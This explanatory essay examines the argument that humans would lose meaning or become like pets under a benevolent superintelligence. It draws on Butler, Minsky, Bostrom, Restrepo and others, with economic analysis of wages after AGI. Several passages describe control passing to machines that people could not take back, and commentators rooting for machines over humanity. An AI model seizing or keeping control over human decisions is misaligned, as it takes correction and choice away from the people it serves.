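# Human meaning and relevance after superintelligence, and the argument that humans would become pets or children

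## What is the argument that humans would become pets or children?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every intellectual task. Much of the writing on the subject is about the danger that such a system would kill people or take power from them by force. Some commentators make a separate argument that people would lose something even if it treated them well. It might cure their diseases, keep the peace and give everyone a comfortable income, but they would no longer have a significant part to play in their own world. Their relationship to the machines would be like a dog's to its owner, or a small child's to the parents who run the household.

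The dog in this comparison may be well cared for, with an owner who feeds it, walks it and pays the vet. But it has no say in where the family lives or whether it will ever have puppies, and the household doesn't depend on anything it does. A small child is in much the same position but grows out of it after a few years. According to the argument, comfortable humans would never grow out of it, so their lives would have less meaning or importance, however much they enjoyed them.

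### The four steps

Writers who use the comparison tend to state it in a sentence or two without explaining the reasoning, which has four steps.

1. Capability: AI does everything that affects outcomes better than people do.
2. Control: AI therefore decides how things go.
3. Meaning: lives whose efforts and choices make no difference lack meaning or importance.
4. Status: to live in the care of a more capable agent that decides for you is to be its pet or its child.

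The conclusion is that human lives would lose meaning or importance even if they were comfortable.

The capability step is a strong forecast. It covers paid work, science, diplomacy, raising children and anything else that affects how things turn out. If AI did most jobs better but left a few important ones to people, the argument would not apply to those people, because they would still have something to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "post-instrumental condition" for a world in which human effort serves no practical purpose.

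Greater ability does not by itself confer the right or the power to decide, so the control step of the argument needs some account of why people would stop giving the orders. Presidents know less about economics than their treasury officials and less about war than their generals, but they still give the orders. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, reported an early account of this kind from the AI researchers he interviewed. They expected fiscal planners, faced with an ever more complicated economy, to gradually delegate control of it to computers. They also expected the Department of Defense to hand the direction of military policy to machines for the sake of efficiency, cost and speed of reaction, and diplomats to leave their judgment to computers that simulated the whole Soviet state.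 In this account, officials give power away one decision at a time because machines decide better or faster.

The same researchers gave a reason why people could not easily take the decisions back. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Darrach that switching off a system that ran a country's defence or economy would be like cutting off its food supply. He added that the Russians were only about three years behind, so a country that switched off its own machines would be at their mercy. If that is right, control could pass to AI without anyone choosing the overall result. This is a prediction about what officials and voters would do, and someone can reject it while fully accepting the capability step.

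Unlike the other steps, the meaning step is a claim about what makes a life go well, so no forecast could establish it. It concerns both people's efforts and their choices, and either can make a difference without the other. An heiress who has never worked may still decide which of two hospitals gets a new wing, so her choices make a difference though her efforts do not. A conscript who digs a trench on orders makes a difference through his effort but not his choices. The argument requires that neither efforts nor choices make a difference, so it needs both the capability step (to make efforts redundant) and the control step (to make choices ineffective).

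A man who visits his sister on Sunday makes a difference to her afternoon, and it is hard to see how a superintelligence would change that merely by running the economy. A defender of the argument has to claim either that a machine would also be better company for the sister, or that differences of this size are too small to give a life meaning. The second claim is much harder to defend to the people those differences affect.

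The status step does not depend on the meaning step. One can think that a dog's life is full of meaning, for a dog, and still think that no adult human should be in the dog's position. The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes this objection in terms of freedom. One can also accept that humans would become like pets or children and deny that this would be wrong. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed something close to this in calling for machines that care about people as a mother cares about her child.

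Two arguments start from the greater capability and control of superintelligence. One is that human life would therefore lose meaning. The other is that humans would have a degrading status, which leads to the stated conclusion only if having the standing of a pet or a child makes a life less important. A reply to one argument may not answer the other.

### Why the argument concerns a good outcome

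The argument assumes that a superintelligence would keep people comfortable and free from suffering, poverty and fear, because only then can we ask whether their lives lack anything else. If it killed everyone, there would be no lives left to lack meaning. If it kept people alive but mistreated them, the mistreatment would be enough to explain what was wrong, without a theory of meaning. Since the argument already assumes comfort, pointing out how comfortable people would be doesn't answer it.

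*The Dangers of ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if an AI loved people and kept them in something like a special ant farm, they would live knowing that something vastly beyond them existed, and humanity would be "no longer anywhere near the frontier". The post compares their position to that of a pet at the vet. The owner takes the animal there out of love but cannot explain the visit, which feels violent to the animal. Similarly, a superintelligence that thought faster and more deeply than people could follow would often seem capricious to them, whether or not its intentions were kind.

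That passage contains two complaints. The first is that humans far from the frontier would lose importance, even if the AI never interfered with anyone. The second, illustrated by the trip to the vet, is that humans would be subject to interference they couldn't understand, which would be objectionable even if they were still doing excellent science. The pet comparison is vivid partly because it combines both complaints, but this also makes it hard to tell which one a given writer objects to.

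Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, is the usual remedy for the dangers of AI, but it does not obviously help here. Conitzer's *Ant-Aligned Humans* imagines humans who have aligned themselves with ants. These humans do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts, rather than taking good care of them by human standards. In one case, a disease spreads that the humans could have contained in various ways if they had spent some time learning about the world. Conitzer concludes that this vision of alignment falls short and looks for a better one.

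He is writing about how to align AI and draws no conclusion about pets. But the example shows a difficulty for anyone who hopes that a superintelligence will make people better off and also leave them in charge. The ants stay in control if their helpers never go beyond the ants' concepts, but they also stay exposed to the disease. Helpers who act on what they know about disease do much better for the ants, but their understanding then determines what happens to the colony. The more a superintelligence knows that people don't, the more good it can do them by acting on reasons they don't grasp. There may be arrangements in between. An adviser can explain a treatment in simple terms and let the patient refuse it. A vet can't do that with a cat, but humans are much better than cats at following an explanation. It is unknown how much of a superintelligence's reasoning could be explained in simple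 terms.

### Meaning, purpose, importance and a role in history

Meaning and importance often occur separately, although the argument's conclusion groups them together as "meaning or importance". Distinguishing the possible losses requires four terms.

*Meaning in life* is what makes a particular person's life worthwhile beyond being pleasant or moral. A life can be pleasant and harm nobody, yet still seem to lack meaning in this sense. Meaning in life differs from the meaning of life, which is about what humanity as a whole is for. A *purpose* is an aim that gives a person a reason to act. *Importance* is how much someone or something matters in a given setting, which can be as small as a family or as large as the universe. *Teleological significance* is the importance that comes from serving an end or having a role in where things are heading.

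For example, a surgeon might be content after retiring at sixty-eight from the hospital where she worked for thirty-five years. On the Monday after her farewell party, the operating list goes ahead without her, and her importance in the hospital has dropped to almost nothing. Her importance in her family may have risen, because she now looks after a grandson on Thursdays. She has lost the purpose that used to get her out of bed at half past five, but she may have found another in restoring an old boat. It would be odd to say that her life had stopped being meaningful, because it still includes her career, her marriage and her friends.

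Suppose she also once devised a way of joining blood vessels that surgeons everywhere now learn. Then she also has some teleological significance, because she played a role in the direction surgery took, and she keeps that significance whether or not she ever thinks about it. A colleague who repaired hernias well for as many years mattered greatly to several thousand patients but had almost no effect on the direction of surgery. Few people would think his life had less meaning than hers.

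Purpose can come without meaning, too. A third surgeon might spend ten years of his retirement suing a neighbour over the height of a hedge. The lawsuit gives him an aim and a reason to act every day, and it keeps him busier than either of his colleagues, but most people would hesitate to call it a worthwhile way to spend that time.

A defender of the pet argument can accept all this and reply that the contented surgeon is the wrong model, because her contentment depends on things a superintelligence would remove. She can look back on a career, which people who grew up after the change could not do. Her grandson needs someone on Thursdays, but if the capability step holds, a machine would mind him better. She could go back to work in an emergency. Human surgeons she trained carry on her work, and if she cares about surgery she can take pride in that. This reply is fair, and it shifts the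 burden of proof. The example shows that a person can lose importance at work, and the purpose that went with it, without losing meaning. Whether someone could lose importance in every setting at once and still have a meaningful life is a harder question, and retired surgeons cannot settle it because none of them has lost importance everywhere.

Unlike the other kinds of significance, teleological significance would, on some views, increase with the arrival of superintelligence. Elon Musk has described humanity as a "bootloader" for digital superintelligence, after the small program that starts a computer's main operating system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* suggests that Musk may have accidentally identified the purpose of human existence. The article is optimistic about this, arguing that many of the most meaningful human pursuits have helped bring about a strange and unexpectedly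 wonderful future. It adds that strangeness has never yet stopped people from identifying with the next generation, even if this time that generation turns out to be silicon.

Taken literally, the bootloader image gives humanity a very large role that ends early, because a bootloader has nothing to do once the operating system is running. The people who built the machines would have been significant, and perhaps so would the ancestors who made them possible, but the builders' grandchildren would have only the memory of it. A role for the species also doesn't automatically give meaning to any one person's life. For example, a dentist who had no part in building AI is no better off because other humans built it.

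### From Butler's horses to Minsky's pets

The comparison with domestic animals predates the computer. The English novelist Samuel Butler made it in a letter published in the *Press* of Christchurch on 13 June 1863, while he was living in New Zealand (Butler, *Darwin Among the Machines*). He signed the letter "Cellarius" (Osborne, *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*), but later editions reprint it under his own name. Butler was applying the ideas in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machines.

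*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, summarizes the argument in Butler's letter. Butler observed that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants ever had. He wrote that by giving them more and more power to regulate themselves and act on their own, we "are ourselves creating our own successors". Machines, free of emotion, would eventually become all that the best and wisest man could dare to aim at. Man would then be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

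Butler described this as an improvement. Man would continue to exist, would even get better, and would probably be happier domesticated under the "beneficent rule of the machines" than in his "present wild state". His evidence was that people, on the whole, treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great kindness. But people also kill cattle and sheep for food, which weakens the comparison.

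Butler's letter already includes the good outcome: his domesticated humans are well off, and their comfort is his only argument for their new condition. But they may still be useful, as horses were in 1863, when people kept teams of them to pull ploughs and coaches, not for company. Butler described subordination, which covers the control and status steps, but he didn't suggest that human labour would lose its value. The capability step in its full form came later.

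Butler returned to the case for comfortable domestication in "The Book of the Machines", a group of chapters in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. He attributed the case to other people and had his speaker reject it. The speaker argues that human numbers have grown on the strength of machines, so civilisation now needs machines almost as much as an animal needs air. People must therefore choose between a great deal of suffering now and a slow decline, until they rank no higher compared with machines than the beasts of the field do compared with humans. "For many seem inclined to acquiesce in so dishonourable a future", he complains, and he then repeats their claim that man would probably be better off. He does not dispute that people would be comfortable. He calls the future "dishonourable" because of their low rank, which makes him an early advocate of the status step in the argument. He does not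 claim in the passage that a domesticated person's life would be empty.

The best-known version is Minsky's. Darrach met him in 1970 at Project MAC, a computing laboratory at MIT, and quoted him as expecting, within three to eight years, a machine with the general intelligence of an average human, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself to genius level within months. Other researchers told Darrach that this timetable was somewhat wishful, and many of them estimated fifteen years instead. Near its end, the article discusses what would happen if a computer in charge of the economy or the nuclear defences put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky said that once computers had control, people might never get it back and would survive at the computers' sufferance, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep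 us as pets."

In context, the remark is about survival. People would be lucky not to be killed, and becoming pets is the best they could hope for after something had gone badly wrong. The four-step argument instead starts from things having gone right. The article's next paragraph comes closer to that argument. The people at Project MAC told Darrach that even without such a catastrophe, a machine more intelligent than man would deal "a severe shock to man's sense of his own worth". Darrach asked whether the human brain was outmoded and whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in protoplasm. Minsky smiled as he answered "And why not?" and described the brain as a computer that happens to be made out of meat, and Darrach was plainly appalled.

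Minsky may not have said exactly the sentence about pets. According to histories of AI, he believed Darrach had misquoted him, but that complaint is best known for concerning the forecast of three to eight years, and it is unclear whether he also disowned the remark about pets. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying, apparently in 1967, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." This nearly reverses the point, because it rules out our being kept as pets, which the *Life* version presents as a lucky outcome. The line is most safely treated as something Darrach attributed to Minsky, and the argument does not depend on Minsky's authority.

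Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, made the comparison again in a 1987 interview with the magazine *Omni*. He could imagine a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to people, and he was rooting for the machines. In 1970 Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, had told Darrach, who visited him hoping to be cheered up, that if humans and machines could not live together without conflict, his loyalties would go to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose. Both men could have accepted that humanity would lose its importance without considering this a tragedy, because something else would carry intelligence forward.

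### Mowshowitz and other present-day versions

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a widely read weekly newsletter on AI. He states the argument's opening steps across several issues from 2026, so readers have to piece his version together.

The clearest passage on capability is in Mowshowitz's *AI #154*, from early February 2026, which responds to a *New York Times* editorial that had called judgment and negotiation uniquely human skills. Mowshowitz replied that AI had already surpassed people at poker and was "clearly having better judgment and negotiating skills than the average human in general". This claim is about present systems and average people, so it falls well short of the capability step, which concerns the best people and everything that affects outcomes. It still matters to the argument because people who accept that machines will out-calculate everyone often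 expect humans to keep their advantage in judgment, and Mowshowitz thinks most of them have already lost it.

Mowshowitz's *AI #156 Part 2*, published later the same month, has a section on control headed "People Will Hand Over Power To The AIs", which he sums up as "They keep telling us they will do this." This is the same forecast Darrach heard in 1970, that people will give the power away and announce it beforehand.

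A third passage is harder to use because it is ambiguous. In *AI #193*, the issue of 5 November, Mowshowitz (2026) summed up a section with "Nothing will stand up to superintelligence," which could be a claim about ability or about power. Anthropic, the AI company, had warned prospective investors that AI might imminently bring about what its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress. Mowshowitz opened the same issue with this warning, which he found highly scary. The warning is relevant to how soon the capability step might come true.

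These passages commit Mowshowitz to a partial version of the capability step and to the control step as a forecast. They don't mention pets, children or the meaning of anyone's life, so they are no basis for attributing the meaning and status steps to him. Both of the February issues also have a section called "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone", and a writer with that worry may object to handing over power because he expects the result to be lethal. Someone could agree with everything Mowshowitz wrote about control without having an opinion on whether a well-kept human would lead a meaningful life.

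Others accept that people might become pets but doubt that this would conflict with human values. A comment on LessWrong, *If you're not supposed to end up as a pet*, supposes that people learn to make AIs that care enough about human thriving to keep humans as pets, but not AIs that care more than that. The commenter cannot see how human values forbid this. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Godshatter" theory, which is popular on the forum, holds that human values are the many separate desires that evolution left behind because each once helped people reproduce. Under this theory, human values would include a dislike of being a pet only if being a pet had harmed reproduction often enough for the aversion to enter the genes. No human ancestor was ever an AI's pet, so the dislike would have to come by extension from the experience of living under much more powerful humans.

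The comment identifies a real gap, since people who find the pet's position repugnant seldom explain which value it violates. But extending the objection to AI does not look far-fetched. Adults resent having others manage their affairs, even competently, and they did not need an evolutionary history with AI to acquire that feeling. The resentment may track something of value, or it may only be a reaction that people brought up differently would not have.

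### Feeling useless, being useless and mattering less

People discussing the argument often conflate three claims: that humans would feel useless, that they would be useless, and that their lives would matter less. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to each claim, and any one of them could be true without the others.

The claim that people would feel useless is about psychology. Researchers at Project MAC predicted a shock to man's sense of his own worth, and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon warned Darrach that the work ethic might crumble too fast and masses of people might "succumb to the diseases of leisure". In the same article, Minsky hoped for the reverse. He said the machine had dehumanised man but could rehumanise him by taking over routine work and low-grade thinking, since billions of people could then spend most of their time as they pleased. Researchers can study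 how people reacted when they stopped working or when machines beat them at what they did best. Reactions may vary with people's temperament, income and their neighbours' attitudes.

People would be useless if everything turned out as well or better without what they do. Whether this is true doesn't depend on how they feel. A four-year-old who stirs the cake mixture feels useful, even though the cake would be in the oven sooner without her. A superintelligence that cared about people's feelings could presumably give everyone tasks like hers, and people might then go through life with a strong but mistaken sense of being necessary. Some critics think this would be worse than an honest feeling of uselessness, a criticism that makes sense only if being useless is bad in itself, apart from how it feels.

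The claim that people's lives would matter less is a value judgment, and it does not follow from uselessness without a further premise. A newborn baby and a grandfather in the last weeks of an illness contribute nothing practical to anyone, yet both matter enormously. The meaning step is meant to supply the missing premise, and cases like these are the first objection to it. Its defenders can answer that the baby matters partly for what she may go on to do and the grandfather partly for what he has done, and that neither reason would apply to a human race with no practical future. That answer is less convincing for a child who will never be able to work and whose parents love her no less for it.

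"Matter less" could mean that people's lives would have less meaning and importance, or that people would have weaker moral claims, so that hurting them would be less wrong. The argument needs only the first meaning. A decent dog owner knows that kicking the dog is wrong and that its pain counts, yet she makes every important decision herself. Insisting on the equal dignity of every human being therefore doesn't rebut the argument, which would be no stronger or weaker if the superintelligence fully respected everyone's rights.

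## Would anything humans do still make a practical difference?

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes the capability step to its limit, describing a post-instrumental condition that covers far more than jobs. People also cook, take evening classes and repaint the spare room for the sake of the results, and in Bostrom's world a machine would produce those results sooner or better. In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton. Having to pay the rent and brush our teeth holds our lives in shape much as the shell holds the insect's soft parts, and no human has ever lived without such necessities.

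### Shallow and deep redundancy

In what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy, machines do everything that people now do for pay. In deep redundancy, even leisure, learning and self-improvement are better achieved without human effort. An accountant who is redundant only in the shallow sense has lost her job to a machine, but she can still get fit, learn Portuguese and see more of her daughters, all of which require her own effort. In a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* that shares its title, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) writes that Bostrom thinks the loss of work is the more superficial problem. Most of the book is about what would happen if human effort were no longer needed for these other pursuits either.

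Exercise is the simplest case. A man who runs three times a week gets a stronger heart and better lungs, which he can't currently get by lying in bed. In Bostrom's example, nanobots (microscopic robots) would condition his body while he slept. He might still run because he likes the cold air, but running would no longer improve his health.

Learning takes effort because study is the only way we have of getting a language or a skill into a brain. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom tells the interviewer, Johnathan Bi, how an AI might instead edit the brain directly. To teach someone Portuguese, it would have to read the connections between their brain cells, perhaps trillions of them, and work out what they encode. It would then have to find changes that added the language without damaging what was already there or altering the person's character too much, and physically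 make them all. Bostrom calls this a task for "mature superintelligence" and says that until then traditional methods, such as reading and talking, are the best available.

So deep redundancy requires both machines that outperform people and inventions like brain editing. Someone could accept that the machines will be built but doubt that anybody will ever learn Portuguese overnight. Even if Bostrom is right about the technology, people might spend a long time in shallow redundancy first.

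Bostrom's most troubling case is bringing up children. Parents now feed a child, keep her safe, teach her to talk and comfort her when she is frightened. *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis's review of his book in Arena Magazine, describes the AI nanny that might replace them. It would be emotionally responsive and would even have flaws, chosen for the child's benefit. If the child would be better off with the nanny, Davis writes, then what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" would always do some harm. The writer Calum Chace, also reviewing the book, adds that people in this world live for a very long time, so even a mother who kept the job would have most of her life left to fill.

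Whether the parents do harm depends on what we compare them with. By any ordinary standard, a couple do not harm their son by raising him themselves just because a richer and more patient couple down the road would have done it better. But the gap between a tired father and a superhuman machine nanny could be much wider, and if the nanny would spare the boy a serious illness, it would be hard to defend refusing its help. The parents could still share the work, letting the nanny watch for illness while they read to him at bedtime. They could also argue that being raised by his own parents is part of what is good for him, and that no nanny could provide this.

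Chace doubts that the world Bostrom describes will arrive. Every problem people solved in the past revealed several new ones, and he suspects this will continue. He may well be right, but new problems would keep people busy only if people were worth using to solve them. If the capability step holds, machines would be better at the new problems too.

### The reply from comparative advantage

The blogger Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may one day be better than humans at every conceivable task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. He relies on the long-established economic principle of comparative advantage, under which total output is greatest when each producer does the work that requires giving up the least other output. Someone can therefore be worth employing at a task that others do better. For example, a venture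 capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from his deals.

To illustrate the principle with invented numbers, suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour on research or on looking after the sick.

| | Research per hour | Care per hour | Research given up for one unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 units | 10 units | 10 units |
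| Person | 1 unit | 0.5 units | 2 units |

Suppose a town has one AI and twenty people, each available for an hour, and needs 10 units of care. The AI is a hundred times better than a person at research and twenty times better at care. But it gives up 10 units of research for each unit of care it provides, while a person gives up only 2. If the AI provides the care and the people do the research, the town gets 20 units of research. If they swap, it gets the same amount of care and 100 units of research. The people therefore make a practical difference even though the AI is better at both tasks.

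This works only because the town has a limited amount of AI. Smith says his argument needs a limit that applies to AI and not to humans, and he thinks computing power, or compute, could be that limit. In his example, an hour's appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and one with a human doctor only $200. But the same compute could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, so the AI does engineering and the patient sees the human. Technologists often object that compute will become extremely cheap. Smith replies that a society with more AI will also be richer and will want more from it, so there will always be something better for the AI to do than its least valuable tasks.

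He is probably right that people would have something useful to do, but that doesn't determine how much they would earn. If an hour of AI costs $1 and the AI can provide half a unit of care in three minutes, the town can buy that care for $0.05. The person needs an hour to provide the same amount, so nobody would pay her more than $0.05 an hour. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that comparative advantage determines who should do which task but doesn't guarantee anyone a wage they can live on. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a human can.) The post adds that about a billion people in Africa cannot afford a healthy diet today, even though comparative advantage applies to them too.

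Whether earning five cents an hour would leave the carer destitute depends on what five cents would buy. At the same prices, a unit of research costs one cent, so she can buy five units with an hour's pay but could produce only one in that hour herself. If demand pushed the price of an AI hour up to $2,000, her hour would be worth up to $100, which is still at most a twentieth of the machine's.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) proves a general version of this result in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that some finite amount of compute can replace any kind of human work and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He measures a worker's skill by *c*, the compute needed to replace it in whichever of the worker's tasks takes the most. In the long run, the worker's wage cannot exceed *A* × *c*, where *A* is the value of what one more unit of compute would produce. For the carer,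 the task that takes the most compute is care, so *c* is a twentieth of an AI hour. If *A* is $1, the limit is again $0.05.

Restrepo also argues that machines would eventually do all "bottleneck" work, perhaps with some people alongside them. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. His likely examples include energy, food and science. Other work, such as hospitality and live performance, may still be done entirely by people because the economy can grow without more of it. So many people are available for this work that it is too cheap to be worth automating, and wages for it stay below the same cap.

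Total income keeps growing with the supply of compute while the human contribution stays the same, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. At the top of the range Restrepo cites, a human brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 10²⁸ for everyone alive. He also cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴, which would make all human thought roughly one part in 10²⁶ of the total. Both estimates are very rough, and the second describes a remote limit. He puts today's computers at 10²¹, still far below the total for human brains.

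Average wages could nonetheless be higher than they were before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines workers who withdraw to a zone without AGI and carry on as before. They would still produce at least the value of their old wages there, so an efficient economy would employ them outside the zone only if they contributed at least that much. The carer who can buy five units of research instead of making one is a small example. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof assumes compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and they would have to outbid the data centres for both.

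Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived, but as Smith explains, stables took up scarce city land and grooms' time that people could use more profitably for something else. Europe's horse population has fallen by 90% since 1890, according to *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*. To keep the same from happening to people, Smith wants laws that stop AI from taking too much of the land and energy they need. People, unlike horses, can vote for such laws. The argument about pets assumes that people would be comfortable anyway, whether through wages or an income that doesn't depend on work.

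Some economists think machines may not gain the advantage in every kind of work in practice. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies Restrepo's assumptions to reflect the observation that moving about and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more computation than mathematics does. If physical tasks are costly enough to automate, people could go on doing essential work for a long time and keep a real share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a role for people in checking what AI agents produce, since someone has to be liable for mistakes. But as the agents improve, fewer people are good enough to check them, and the paper predicts that only a small number of experts will end up doing this work. If either account is right, the capability step is false for some workers, at least for a time.

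Comparative advantage means that human work could still make a difference even if AI is better at everything, but it gives much less reason to think that work would be important. Suppose the town had a million AIs instead of one. If the twenty carers stayed at home, one machine would spend an hour on care, and the town would lose a millionth of its machine time. Similarly, Restrepo argues that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in his AGI world "we would not be missed."

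He is describing economic output, which doesn't include everything people do for each other. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns against equating human worth with the market's demand for labour. The warning is sound, and neither a low wage nor a full-time job would prove whether people still mattered.

### What people want from people

Sometimes we care who does something, and someone else doing it better is no substitute. *What Will Remain for People to Do* lists a preference for human providers among the reasons some paid work would survive, along with comparative advantage and moral limits on what machines should do. Bostrom gave Bi the examples of priests, prostitutes and politicians, whose customers or constituents might insist on a human even if a machine were functionally identical. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects a "relational sector"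 to grow around goods whose value is inseparable from the person who provides them. He compares this change to the shift that moved 40% of American workers off farms.

If Imas is right, Restrepo's cap on wages would not apply in this sector, because no amount of compute could replace the provider. Restrepo thinks that enough compute would make up for almost any lack of human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and he asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. He also asks whether we would deny sick children superhuman medical care because it lacked the human touch. This is persuasive for medicine, since parents want a doctor to make their child healthy. It is less persuasive for anything we want partly because of who it comes from. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised another doubt, asking Imas whether people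 doing services for other people could ever be a big part of an economy.

Friendship, which mostly happens outside the economy, is a harder test of whether humans would still make a difference. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, told Bostrom about a friend who would rather discuss her problems with an AI than with some of her other friends. She still preferred talking to him, but he wondered whether that would change. Greenberg said it mattered to him whether his conversation partner was conscious, and that talking to an AI without feelings would lose much of its meaning. Bostrom replied that people might get out of the habit of asking whether an AI was conscious, and that some AI companions might in fact be. He also suspected that people who grew up with AI companions might not share the preference for human company.

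A perfect imitation would therefore remove some of the demand but not all of it. If Greenberg wants a listener with feelings, a conscious machine would do. Chace likewise concludes that conscious machines could do the jobs that employers or customers reserve for conscious workers. But many of our attachments are to particular people. A girl who wants her mother at the school play would not be satisfied with a kinder woman instead, or with a robot. Bostrom accepts this about parents. He told Bi that if a robot replaced a parent and nobody ever noticed, something would still be lost for anyone who cares about truth in relationships, because a different being would have taken the parent's place.

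The girl would be just as happy that evening with an imitation of her mother that she couldn't detect. But she wanted her mother to be there, and her mother wasn't. In her place, most of us would want to be told, though someone who thinks that only experiences matter will say she has lost nothing.

Testimony is similar. People listening to a woman describe losing her house in a flood want to hear from someone who went through it, even if a machine with access to every camera in the valley could describe the water more accurately. The machine could also report her feelings in better prose than hers, but only second-hand. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) makes a related claim about art and ideas. He thinks a love song means something to Taylor Swift's audience because a woman in love is singing it, and that philosophy by Hegel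 or Kant has a special meaning because it came from a human being.

Worship may be the clearest case, because having a machine do it would defeat its purpose. *Book Review*, Astral Codex Ten's blog post on *Deep Utopia*, points out that we can't build robots to go to church for us at Easter or fast for us on Yom Kippur. But the reviewer doubts how much of religion would survive. If superintelligence established which religion was true, going to church might feel like filing a tax return, and people whose needs were all met might have nothing to pray for. The point about prayer seems too hasty, since believers also pray to give thanks for what they have.

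These goods show that the capability step is false as it stands. When the result we care about includes who brought it about, a machine can't produce it. Defenders of the pet argument can concede this without giving up much, since pets are irreplaceable in the same way. A dog's owner wants that dog, and a better robot dog wouldn't console her for losing it. Being irreplaceable to someone is a real kind of importance, but a pet can have it and still have no say in where the household lives.

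### Cowen's surfeit of meaning

In the DeepMind talk on 8 July, Cowen predicted "a surfeit of meaning for quite a long time", the opposite of the usual worry about the years ahead. He thinks people will have to rebuild every institution around AI, including Washington think tanks, Hollywood and government, and he calls this the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. He expects the difficulty to be coping with so much meaning, which he thinks will be exhausting. He already works harder because of AI, and he thinks an eighteen-year-old has even more reason to, because those who learn to use it early will be far ahead of those who wait.

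Cowen does not say how many decades this will last. He speaks of the foreseeable future in the lives of the people in the room, and he rejects the view of some people he knows at Anthropic that it could all be over in a year or two. He compares AI with electricity, which took the United States forty years to distribute properly, though he expects AI to take less time. He is 64 and predicts that he will never see the "leisure dividend", the free time that AI should eventually bring, unless AI also greatly extends his life. He allows that people may sit around playing the flute and petting sheep in the very distant future.

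His claim is about the transition, and he leaves open how it ends. Someone who accepted everything he says could still expect the pet argument to apply to his audience's great-grandchildren, or sooner if he is wrong that human bottlenecks will slow the pace. The people behind those bottlenecks certainly make a difference, but it may be only one of timing, as when an official's signature determines whether a project starts this week or next month.

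Many of the jobs he foresees also depend on people still wanting humans to do them. He expects Peruvians to prefer a human adviser who listens to their concerns about AI, whether or not an AI would do it better. He expects people to debate where political legitimacy lies even though AIs will debate it better, because "I don't think we're just going to let them do it." He also predicts a boom in paid work as experimental subjects, since regulators will want drugs tested on humans. These activities would keep people busy and give them a purpose, but it is less clear whether they would give them meaning. Work as a test subject, in particular, may not reassure people who worry about ending up like animals in someone else's care.

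### Raising human abilities

The capability step compares AI with people as they are now, but people might change. Human enhancement means raising people's abilities beyond their present limits, for example with drugs, genetic changes or brain implants, or by merging with AI so that a person thinks partly with machinery. Bostrom expects human nature to become "fully malleable" in the world he describes, and he told Bi that enhancement might make later generations much better at philosophy than we are. If enhanced people could match the machines' abilities, they could contribute as much.

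Keeping up might be difficult, however. A machine's designers can start from scratch, while an enhanced person has to keep enough of the original brain to still count as a person. If most of the improvement comes from the added machinery, the human part may still be redundant. *Book Review* makes a similar point about sport. Once athletes have robot bodies, hitting a ball well depends on how well the body is built, and the richest player wins. The same could be true of a scientist whose discoveries came from an implant.

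The more serious objection is that the enhanced being might be a different person from the one who was enhanced. One of the stories in *Deep Utopia*, which *Book Review* retells, is about a rich man who leaves his fortune to a foundation for the benefit of his space heater. The trustees can't think what would benefit a heater, so they attach an AI to it, and the heater gradually becomes conscious and then superintelligent. A character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater had wanted to be disconnected and remain a heater. Arguably, the heater gained nothing, and the trustees only attached a new mind to it. Attaching a superintelligence to a human brain might likewise create a new mind without benefiting the brain's owner.

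But unlike a heater, a person has memories and wishes that could carry over through enhancement. Children become adults who know and can do far more than they could at three, and nobody thinks the three-year-old has been replaced. Cowen opened his talk with the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its owners have replaced every plank, and pointed out that the molecules in our bodies turn over too. If enhancement were gradual, and at each stage the person remembered the earlier ones and endorsed the next change, it would look more like growing up than like being replaced. This argument weakens as the steps get bigger. Bostrom sets the condition that brain editing should not change someone's personality too much, which implies that some edits would.

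Remaining the same person is also different from remaining human. Davis, in Arena Magazine, thinks that anyone who lived to see Bostrom's world would change and would want to, so its inhabitants would mostly be posthuman or not biological at all. She would like to be one of them, and wouldn't mind losing her humanity as long as she was there to enjoy the result. But for someone who cares whether humans will still have a part to play, a world run by posthumans who used to be human is not obviously a success, even if they are still the same people.

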